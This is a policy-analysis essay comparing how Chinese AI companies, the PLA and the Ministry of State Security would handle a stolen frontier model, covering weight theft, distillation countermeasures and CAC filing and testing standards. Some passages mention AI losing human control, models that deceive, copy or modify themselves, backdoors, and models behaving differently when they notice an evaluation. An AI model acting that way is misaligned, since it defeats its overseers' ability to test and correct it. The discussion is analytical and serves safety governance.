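# Safety practice at China's leading AI companies compared with the AI work of its military and security services

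## The organisations compared and what counts as safety practice

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu sell chatbots, coding tools and access to their advanced AI models, mostly to civilian customers. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also use AI, as does the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian service for foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. The companies sign public safety pledges, submit models to a regulator and publish some safety research. The PLA and the MSS disclose little about how they test or restrain the AI they run.

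That contrast bears on a scenario that security researchers now plan for, the theft of a frontier model, meaning a model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. A model stolen from an American developer could end up with a company, a military body or a security service. The recipient is whichever of them runs the model, and the question is how much the care taken would depend on which one it was. They differ in chips and engineers, and some might struggle to run the model, but the comparison assumes that all of them could, because it concerns how careful they would be and not how capable they are.

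### Model weights and what theft removes

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it produces for a given input. They are stored in files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) treated the weights as the main thing to guard because they condense nearly everything expensive about making a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the files avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might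 work it out from them.

Ordinary customers reach a commercial model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can log and filter requests, close the account of someone who asks for help with an attack, fix a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that runs on somebody else's machines. The copy keeps behaviour that training has built into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but its holder can remove much of that by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. If the developer discovers a flaw after a theft, the flaw stays in the stolen copy unless the thief finds and repairs it. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly.

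Weight theft differs from distillation, the form of copying that American officials most often allege against Chinese companies. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model large numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale, and judged that the Chinese government likely knew, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Because a distiller depends on the developer's servers, the developer can use the countermeasures in the agencies' advisory, which include varying its answers, limiting how much reasoning it reveals and quietly routing a suspect account to a weaker model, but none of these work against someone who has stolen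 the weights.

### The companies

Most of the evidence on the commercial side comes from five companies. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and it mainly serves domestic institutions, as NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO* reported when the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In July it changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., and it plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise about 15 billion yuan, according to IT之家's *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026). Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models, which developers use around the world. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, works on self-driving taxis and makes the Ernie models. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot AI makes the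 Kimi models.

These companies differ a good deal in size. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as having tight limits on computing power and each concentrating on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has its own cloud and can maintain a family of models. All five companies publish the weights of at least some models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Baidu was late to do this, and its chief executive had been among the most vocal defenders of closed models in China before the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025.

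The companies answer first to their owners. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and Zhipu must put share issues and changes to its articles of association to a shareholder vote. DeepSeek is mostly owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who still held 67.4 per cent after its latest funding round, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. The companies also answer to regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They must file a model with the CAC before offering it to the public.

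### The PLA and the MSS

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and through it to the Communist Party. The civilian ministries that supervise companies do not command the PLA. Its most important institutions for AI research are the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing and the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, both directly under the Commission. The Academy is the PLA's senior research institute and works on doctrine as well as technology. The university trains officers and engineers and built the Tianhe supercomputers. A stolen model that reached the PLA might go to researchers who study it or to an operational unit that wants to use it immediately, and the two could well treat it differently.

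The MSS is a separate organisation, which the government created in 1983 out of the police ministry's counter-intelligence department and the Party's own investigation department (Greitens 2025, *Counter-Espionage and State Security*). Its first concern was foreign infiltration at home, and domestic counter-espionage remains central to its work, but foreigners know it better for hacking. Analysts whom Greitens cites think MSS-linked groups have probably overtaken the PLA's in the sophistication and breadth of their operations. American investigators link the ministry to Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into major US telephone companies. Estimates of the ministry's size are weak. The figure of 800,000 personnel that Greitens repeats comes from one anonymous FBI official.

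Much of the ministry's work happens in provincial and municipal bureaus. For most of their history, these bureaus answered both to their superiors in the MSS and to local Party authorities, which controlled staff numbers and most of the budget. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved the power to appoint and supervise local officials up the ministry's own hierarchy, an arrangement the Party calls vertical leadership. Bureaus also buy hacking services from private contractors. One of these, i-Soon, became known abroad in 2024 when its internal files leaked. A model supplied to "the MSS" could therefore go to a central laboratory, a provincial bureau or a small firm working for a bureau, and the ministry's control over the model would presumably weaken in that order.

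### What "national champion" means

A national champion is a company, private or state-owned, that the Chinese state favours as a leader in a strategic technology. The term's use in AI dates fairly clearly from November 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to build "open innovation platforms", each in its own field. Meng and Dai reported the choice in the South China Morning Post as the first batch of national champions in AI. The ministry assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, the "smart city" to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek, a voice-technology company. SenseTime, a computer-vision company, later became the fifth. The ministry added ten more platforms in August 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the ministry's guidance. China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation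 AI* (2019) lists Huawei, Xiaomi and the online retailer JD.com in that group.

DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* explains that a chosen company gains access to regional projects and public data, and that the government expects it in return to help coordinate technical standards and support smaller firms. None of these terms concerns the safety of frontier models, and the fields assigned to Baidu and Alibaba in 2017 did not include language models.

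Zhipu is a champion in a looser sense than Baidu and Alibaba, which were officially appointed. It did not exist in 2017, and the ministry did not choose it in 2019. Its claim to the label rests on its state investors and customers. Several local government funds have invested in it, and NDTV Profit links that backing to the contracts it has won from state-owned enterprises. Zhipu's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), a notice of voting results, also shows that a fund of the national social security system holds a small stake of about 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for Tang Jie, one of the founders.

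DeepSeek and Moonshot hold no such appointment, though DeepSeek has been developing closer ties to the state. The state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom joined its latest funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described the round as including some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

A company that China's industrial policy favours does not necessarily supply the military. WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026) reported that the US Department of Defense put Alibaba and Baidu on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, citing their ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and that both companies rejected the description. How far such companies serve the PLA depends on military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and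 universities into military technology.

### Six parts of safety practice

Safety practice, or care, means what an organisation does to prevent harm from a model. It has six parts. Several concern agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Finding out whether a model can give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, or can act beyond human control | Testers give a model a replica of a company network and record how far it breaks in |
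| Limits on misuse | Stopping people from using the model to do harm | A provider closes the account of a customer who asks for ransomware |
| Containment of agents | Keeping an agent away from systems outside its task | An agent works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the internet |
| Protection of the weights | Preventing theft or leaks of the model itself | Staff query the model through an interface that does not let them copy the files |
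| Incident reporting | Telling people outside the team when something goes wrong | An operator informs a regulator that an agent has entered another company's server |
| Outside scrutiny | Letting people without a stake in the model check it | A government institute runs its own tests on a company's model |

Outside scrutiny counts as a separate part of safety practice because an organisation's own results are not always reliable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. The centre has evaluated DeepSeek's models, but it could not evaluate a model that the PLA kept on a closed network.

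An organisation can be good at one part of safety practice and poor at another. A military laboratory that keeps a stolen model on an isolated network, in a guarded building, with vetted staff, protects the model's weights well, perhaps better than most companies could. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer might need government help to reach the highest levels of protection for the know-how behind its models, because those levels call for measures such as shielded facilities and government-standard vetting. Armies and intelligence services already have these. The isolated network also helps to contain an agent, as long as the agent stays on it. Yet the same laboratory may never test for loss of control, meaning a model or agent that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Its staff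 would then learn how the agent behaves only when they connected it to a real target. The laboratory's secrecy would also exclude outsiders who might have pointed out the missing tests.

By contrast, a company that publishes a model's weights may test the model and document the results, and outsiders can check them, but it has given up protecting those weights and lost most of its power to limit misuse. As RAND has pointed out, guarding any single copy of a model is pointless once the model is public. This makes the Chinese companies hard to judge on weight security, since a record of publishing weights is little evidence of how well a company would guard weights it wanted to keep secret.

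### The word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety, which in English is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is mostly about adversaries. The word appears in 人工智能安全, which translators render as "AI safety", and in 国家安全部, the Ministry of State Security. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and their choice can make a Chinese document look more or less like a Western one than it is.

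The Chinese title of the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, for example, refers to *anquan* commitments, while the English version refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, thought the pledge strongly resembled Western thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project, a research group that studies political language in China, disputed that reading and pointed to standards that the CAC released a few months later, with input from ten of the signatories. The standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity. They also require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standards,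 treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave stock statements about government policy, while Alibaba's named some programmes and praised official ones.

This is good evidence of what the regulator prioritises in models for the public. It is weaker evidence of what companies test for their own purposes, and China Media Project acknowledges that their internal benchmarks vary. The word *anquan* alone is not evidence for or against care, so a Chinese statement about *anquan* counts as evidence of care only where it commits someone to one of the six parts. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent counts, but a test of whether it will discuss Taiwan's democratisation does not, even when both are in the same question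 bank.

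## Three views on whether the recipient matters

Few authors have asked whether Zhipu would handle a stolen model more carefully than the PLA or the MSS would. Writers on the theft of model weights mostly treat China as a single recipient. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* is more specific than most. It predicts that stolen models will strengthen China's military and cyber capabilities, and notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models. Writers on Chinese safety practice usually compare Chinese companies with American ones and do not discuss the PLA.

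Their arguments still point to three answers. The first is that a company would take more care than a military or intelligence body, because it answers to outsiders. The second is that the recipient hardly matters. The third is that for some risks a military or intelligence body would take more care than a company. Each answer is partly a reconstruction, because the people who come closest to it have argued for some of its premises, but hardly any of them has compared a company with the PLA or the MSS.

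### A company would take more care

1. A Chinese AI company answers to a regulator, to foreign customers, to investors, and to researchers who read its papers and test its models.
2. These outsiders can make carelessness expensive, so the company gets used to testing its models and limiting their misuse.
3. The PLA and the MSS answer to none of these outsiders.
4. The company would treat a stolen model as it treats its own, even though it could not admit to having it.

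Conclusion: a stolen model would receive more care at a company than in the PLA or the MSS.

The people closest to this view argue for the first two premises. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse argues against the reasoning that Americans can ignore AI safety because China does not care about it. Tse founded Concordia AI, a research group on AI safety and governance based in Beijing and Singapore. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, he said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them.

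Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment make a more detailed case. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined a framework of AI risks, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, that the CAC guided and Alibaba and Huawei helped to write. They concluded that its main audience was domestic, which makes it more likely to shape what companies have to do than a document written for diplomats. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, traced how Chinese scientists and policy advisers took up ideas about catastrophic risk, partly through international meetings, and argued that such ideas can "naturally diffuse" between political systems. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that the Chinese companies' pledges closely resemble those that developers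 from around the world made at a summit in Seoul.

None of these scholars claims that China puts safety first. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. AI Frontiers warns that the convergence does not mean concern is high in absolute terms.

Of the four kinds of outsider in the first premise, the regulator has the most direct hold on a company. In 2023, according to CNA, Chinese companies delayed launching chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Sceptics doubt that a regulator in a one-party state could stand up to a company with powerful friends. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes a hypothetical case in which China gradually stops complying with an AI treaty. Laboratories and local officials press the regulators, who begin by tolerating a little under-reporting on a training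 run. The 2023 delays actually happened, but they involved products for the public and a regulator concerned mainly with content.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, since chatbots and other text services earn little at home (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that firms planning to expand abroad often resist offers of state investment, because a state shareholder can put off foreign customers. These firms have a reason to look trustworthy, but a customer worried about Chinese state ownership may not care whether they test for loss of control.

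Investors have had less time to exert influence. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax had to describe their businesses in detail when they went public, and Concordia AI welcomed the documents in *AI Safety in China #25* as a new view into how developers talk about safety. These disclosures to shareholders contain no evidence that any shareholder has asked for more testing.

The argument that researchers can press Chinese companies to be more careful rests on Chinese safety research that resembles Western work. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, matches Chinese safety papers to Western ones almost one to one, including a pair on whether models behave differently when they notice an evaluation. But much of the best evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a state-backed institute and not one of the companies that might run a stolen model.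 It has tested Chinese and foreign models with the British government's evaluation software. Triolo, who admires the institute's work, found little public evidence that it can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu. Its methods make a company more careful only if the company chooses to use them.

The third premise is easier to defend, at least where outsiders are concerned. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Foreign researchers cannot download the PLA's models, and no customer can take business elsewhere. But the PLA does answer to the Party, and Sheehan and Singer count among the Party's fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. That fear gives the leadership a reason to demand care from its army as well as from its companies, though outsiders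 would have trouble finding out whether it has done so.

The view depends on its fourth premise. The regulator, customers, investors and researchers all respond to models that a company announces or sells, and a company would probably not announce or sell a stolen one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee sees little profit in offering a stolen model to the public. The thief would struggle to match the original developer's prices, and if the stolen model was unreleased, the developer could respond by releasing its best model. His example is Russia, which lacks computing power. Alibaba has its own cloud and might compete better on price, but it would still risk exposing the theft. A company would therefore be more likely to use the model in-house, perhaps to write software or help train its own models, where these outsiders would not see it.

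Someone who holds this view can reply that a company would still know how to test a secret model, because it would still have its test sets, its monitoring software and engineers who know what can go wrong. The reply is reasonable, but it is a reconstruction, since neither Tse nor the Carnegie scholars wrote about a stolen model. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects decisions about AI safety in both China and the United States to follow "the cold calculus of national (and political) self-interest". If so, the company would keep its safety habits only as long as it saw some benefit in them.

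### The recipient hardly matters

Two separate arguments lead to this conclusion. One of them starts from the ties between the companies and the state:

1. The Party can direct any Chinese company, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence and security services.
2. Military-civil fusion carries useful technology from companies to the PLA and the MSS.
3. If a company, the PLA or the MSS obtained a stolen model, the others would therefore soon be able to use it.

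Conclusion: it makes little difference which of them received the model first.

Versions of the first premise are common in American and British writing about China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, describes Chinese laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Party. It argues that if one of them had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Party would have had first access to it. Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it competes with these laboratories and would be an obvious target for theft. Ian Williams, in the British magazine The Spectator, says without qualification that the law requires all Chinese companies to assist Beijing's intelligence and security agencies.

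The second premise appears in debates about copying. Just Security, an American journal of national security law, argues that the US government should stop Chinese laboratories from extracting the capabilities of American models through distillation, because military-civil fusion could carry those capabilities into military and intelligence systems. Stolen weights could presumably reach those systems the same way. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that the trade secrets, capabilities and hardware China steals feed both its economy and its military.

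American officials come close to this view mainly in their actions. The US government has listed Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies, and in March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The academy belongs to the network that represents China in international talks on AI safety. According to AI Frontiers, the government generally justifies such listings by ties to foreign military activity, so it evidently did not treat the academy's interest in safety as proof of distance from the PLA.

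This argument needs the third premise, and the first two do not establish it. The state can have the legal power to demand a model without having a working arrangement for obtaining it. Some firms turn down state investment for fear of losing foreign customers, so companies do not always welcome the state's involvement, although refusing an investor is much easier than refusing an order from the MSS. The argument also requires models to move in both directions between companies and the state. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might well keep it from companies, since every additional person who knew of the theft could expose it. If models moved only from companies to the state, the recipient would matter, because both would have a model stolen by a company, but only the MSS would have one it stole itself.

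The other argument for the same conclusion does not depend on any tie between the companies and the state:

1. A company's safety work consists mainly of what the regulator requires.
2. The regulator mainly requires control of political content, which does nothing to make a stolen frontier model less useful for cyberattacks or easier to contain.
3. The PLA and the MSS take little less care than this with the dangers that remain.

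Conclusion: a stolen model would lose little if it went to the PLA or the MSS instead of a company.

Graylin states the first premise most clearly. He reports that companies at the 2026 conference generally treated safety as a "compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people he spoke to partly blamed American chip controls, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. For the second premise, he cites contacts close to the regulator who said it defines safety in practice as security and control of information. China Media Project reached a similar judgement from the wording of the CAC's standards, and considered parts of the Chinese approach unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

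Anthropic also takes this view. It accepts that more and more Chinese researchers worry about AI risk, but argues that their concern has not produced practices "on par with labs in the US", citing how few companies have published safety results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reviewed models from seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and described the threats they pose as concrete and in several cases immediate.

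Triolo, writing alongside Graylin about the same conference, was more hopeful. He saw a growing network of institutes that treat safety as an engineering problem and no longer mainly as a matter of content. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing the companies that build and sell models, while Triolo was mostly describing the institutes that evaluate them. If a company obtained a stolen model, the model's safety would depend on the people Graylin met.

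The argument from thin care depends on its premise about the PLA and the MSS, the one premise that the critics have not defended. They usually compare Chinese companies with American laboratories. A Chinese company could do far less for safety than an American laboratory and still do much more than a provincial bureau of the MSS. Moving the model from the company to the bureau would then remove real protection. The critics may think that no worthwhile protection would be lost, but they have not said so.

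The two arguments are independent, so an objection to one does not answer the other. Proof that Alibaba can keep a model from the PLA would defeat the argument from ties to the state, but it would not show how well Alibaba tests its models. Evidence of thorough testing would answer the argument that Alibaba takes too little care, but the PLA might still get the model. Close ties could even spread good practice, if engineers from a careful company set up the model for the PLA and brought their tests with them.

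### For some risks, a company would take less care

1. A stolen model can do harm because its weights spread to other people, or because it acts against the wishes of whoever runs it.
2. A military or intelligence body has its own reasons to prevent both: it wants to keep an advantage secret, and it wants its systems to obey orders.
3. A company wants to put products on the market fast and may publish weights to attract users, after which nobody can withdraw them.
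4. The PLA and the MSS act on their reasons for caution by testing and restraining a model before they use it.

For these two kinds of harm, the PLA or the MSS would therefore handle a stolen model more carefully than a company would.

The conclusion does not cover harm that the recipient intends. If the MSS orders a model to break into a foreign telephone company and the model does so, the model has obeyed perfectly. Obedience protects people from accidents and loss of control, but not from the person giving the orders.

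The nearest support comes from research on what Chinese defence experts write for each other. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) found that many of them, including writers in the PLA, have misgivings about using AI they cannot trust and fear that losing control of it could escalate a conflict. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* describes the escalation they fear as "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic". Bresnick does not conclude that a stolen model would be safer with the PLA; that step is a reconstruction. He makes no claim about how much influence these writers have, and they mostly favour building the systems anyway.

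In War on the Rocks (2025), an author who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy made a similar argument about American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for disclosure and oversight of AI developers. The author replied that transparency alone cannot manage the dangers of systems that may one day exceed human intelligence, including loss of control and malicious users. Someone who accepts this argument for American laboratories has less reason to assume that the most open Chinese organisation is the safest.

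A good deal of evidence supports the premise about publishing weights. Anthropic points out that Chinese companies often publish the weights of models that could help with attacks. According to Graylin and colleagues, heads of laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to stop. Graylin attributes this openness more to commercial than to political considerations. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials must have found the risk acceptable, since Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The practice could change. Anthropic sees Chinese laboratories starting to keep their best models to themselves, and reports in July 2026 indicated that the authorities were considering export controls on advanced models. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* calls the controls that followed "not the end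 of open weight".

All of this concerns models that the companies trained themselves. If a company published stolen weights, the original developer could find evidence of the theft by comparing the files with its own. The company might more plausibly use the stolen model to train a new one and publish the new one instead. That would spread some of the stolen model's capabilities, and the company could present the result as its own work.

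State secrecy is also less certain than the second premise suggests. The Academy of Military Sciences could probably guard a set of weights well, but an MSS contractor like i-Soon, whose own files leaked, might not. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security, CNA reported. His warning is a reason to defend Chinese networks against such models, but it doesn't show how his officers would handle a model of their own.

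The view depends on its fourth premise. A commander who wants an obedient system may insist on months of testing, or may assume that a system that has obeyed so far will keep obeying. The Chinese defense experts whose papers Bresnick reviewed worry that the PLA's testing is not rigorous enough. If they are right, the PLA might want to control a stolen model and still not know whether it had control.

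### Where the views part

It is possible to agree with more than one of these views by taking the parts of safety practice separately. A company might do more to test a stolen model for dangerous capabilities, for instance, while a PLA laboratory did more to protect its weights. Which combination is right depends on the following questions of fact:

1. Do Chinese rules require tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and do they reach a model that a company uses only in-house, or one that the PLA or the MSS runs? If the rules stop at public products, the regulator would give a company little reason to be careful with a stolen model.
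2. Do the companies keep their safety pledges and publish results beyond what the regulator demands? The argument from thin care assumes that they do not.
3. How do the companies' models behave when outsiders test them, and what do the companies do after an incident? Published policies may describe more care than the models show, or less.
4. Do the misgivings of PLA writers lead to testing and restraint in the PLA's own projects? Without that link, a wish for obedience would not make the PLA a more careful recipient.
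5. Do the MSS and its contractors test and contain the AI they use, and can they keep it secret? The PLA's habits are poor evidence here, because the MSS does different work.
6. Can a company keep a model from the PLA and the MSS, and would either of them pass a stolen model to a company? If models move freely in both directions, the first recipient hardly matters.
7. How much of a company's care would last if it had to hide the model from the regulator, customers, investors and researchers? If most of it would disappear, a company loses its main advantage over the PLA and the MSS.

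## What Chinese rules require of AI developers and whom they leave out

China regulates AI mainly through ministerial rules subordinate to its general laws on networks, data and personal information. The most important for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies, none of them the MSS or a military body. The Measures are the basis for filing a model with the CAC.

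### One model's route through filing

To offer a new GLM model as a chatbot to people in mainland China, Zhipu has to file if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. A draft from April 2023 went further and required a security assessment for any generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Under the final wording, a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would have to file, but a tool that only writes descriptions of spare parts might not.

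Zhipu then assesses its own service. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a provider that files a model should test it and submit the report. Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, write the document. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and supporting arrangements such as complaint channels. Zhipu also has to file the service's algorithm. That duty predates the chatbots. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace it to rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on synthetic content from 2023.

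The company submits its application to its local cyberspace office, which for Zhipu is Beijing's, and the national CAC completes the filing. Officials can ask for the sources and types of the training data, the rules for labelling it and an explanation of the algorithm, and the company must give them technical help. The CAC then adds the service to a public list, and the company must show the model's name and filing number in the product.

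A business that builds an app on a filed model follows a lighter procedure called registration (登记), which the local office handles alone. If a travel agency connected its booking app to Zhipu's filed model, it would register the app but not have to file the model again.

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 services and registration for 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace rose during 2026, from 48 new filings in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) to 133 in September and October. The CAC's notice doesn't include test scores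 or the number of failed applications, so outsiders can learn that a model passed, but not how well it did or how hard it is to pass.

Zhipu's duties continue after launch. If it finds that a customer is using the chatbot to break the law, it has to warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep the records and report to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, Zhipu has to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the incident. These duties apply to customers who write ransomware as well as those who write banned political material, so they are a real limit on misuse. The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend the service and impose penalties under general laws.

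### What the tests measure

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, contains the current tests. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it succeeded TC260's document when it took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Compliance is officially recommended rather than mandatory, but one of the standard's stated purposes is to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble getting a model filed.

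The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups, and the question bank must cover all of them:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 20 | 140 |
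| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The bank needs at least 2,000 questions in all, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 from among the 31 risks. Core socialist values account for about a quarter of the risks and 35 per cent of the questions whose subject the standard fixes. That group includes narrowly political subjects, such as subversion of state power, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence, pornography and false information. Together with discrimination, it accounts for 17 of the 31 risks and three-quarters of the fixed questions.

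Assessors test the model by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random and checking the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions automatically, using keyword lists and classifiers (models trained to recognise forbidden content). In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The assessors judge the model's output before any filter has changed it, so a company cannot pass by filtering the answers of a model that would otherwise fail.

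In a separate test of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused all political questions would fail.

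The rules also set numerical thresholds for training data and keyword filters. A company may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, the company must manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk listed under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the company must update it every week.

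The standard only partly supports what Graylin heard about the regulator's focus on controlling information. Political content has the largest keyword quotas, but most of the fixed questions are about other harms. However, all of the tests of the model assess the content of its answers rather than its capabilities.

### Dangers without a test

The 31 risks do not include help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. A conscientious company could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or danger to people's health, and the assessors would mark down a harmful answer. But they would learn only whether the model gives such an answer when asked, not how much it could help someone who had removed its refusals or how far it would get if it tried to break into a network.

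The scoring is also poorly suited to rare and serious failures, because it counts every failed answer the same. If 99 of a model's 1,000 answers insulted some profession and one explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the model could still reach 90 per cent.

TC260's 2024 document did mention these dangers. One passage called on providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The passage included no test or pass mark, and the 2025 standard omits it. The drafters seem more likely to have dropped it because an assessor could not check it than because the regulator had lost interest. The new standard gives an evaluation method for almost everything it requires, and the CAC has since backed several documents that deal with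 loss of control at greater length. Whatever the reason, the omission has the same effect on what a company must do to get a model filed.

Some of the standard's less prominent requirements would be useful for a powerful model. Companies have to audit their development software for security holes, inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), watch for attacks in what users type, and reassess the model after important updates. They also have to separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers, to prevent leaks and improper access. This is the closest the standard comes to protecting the model's weights. It has no requirements for containing agents. CSET, which translated the standard, was unsure how far anyone could enforce the stricter parts in an industry where competition is so fierce and new models appear so often.

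### Loss of control in guidance and in binding rules

Chinese regulators have dealt with loss of control over AI mostly through guidance. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's direction. The first edition said that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to Reuters. The second, in 2025, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

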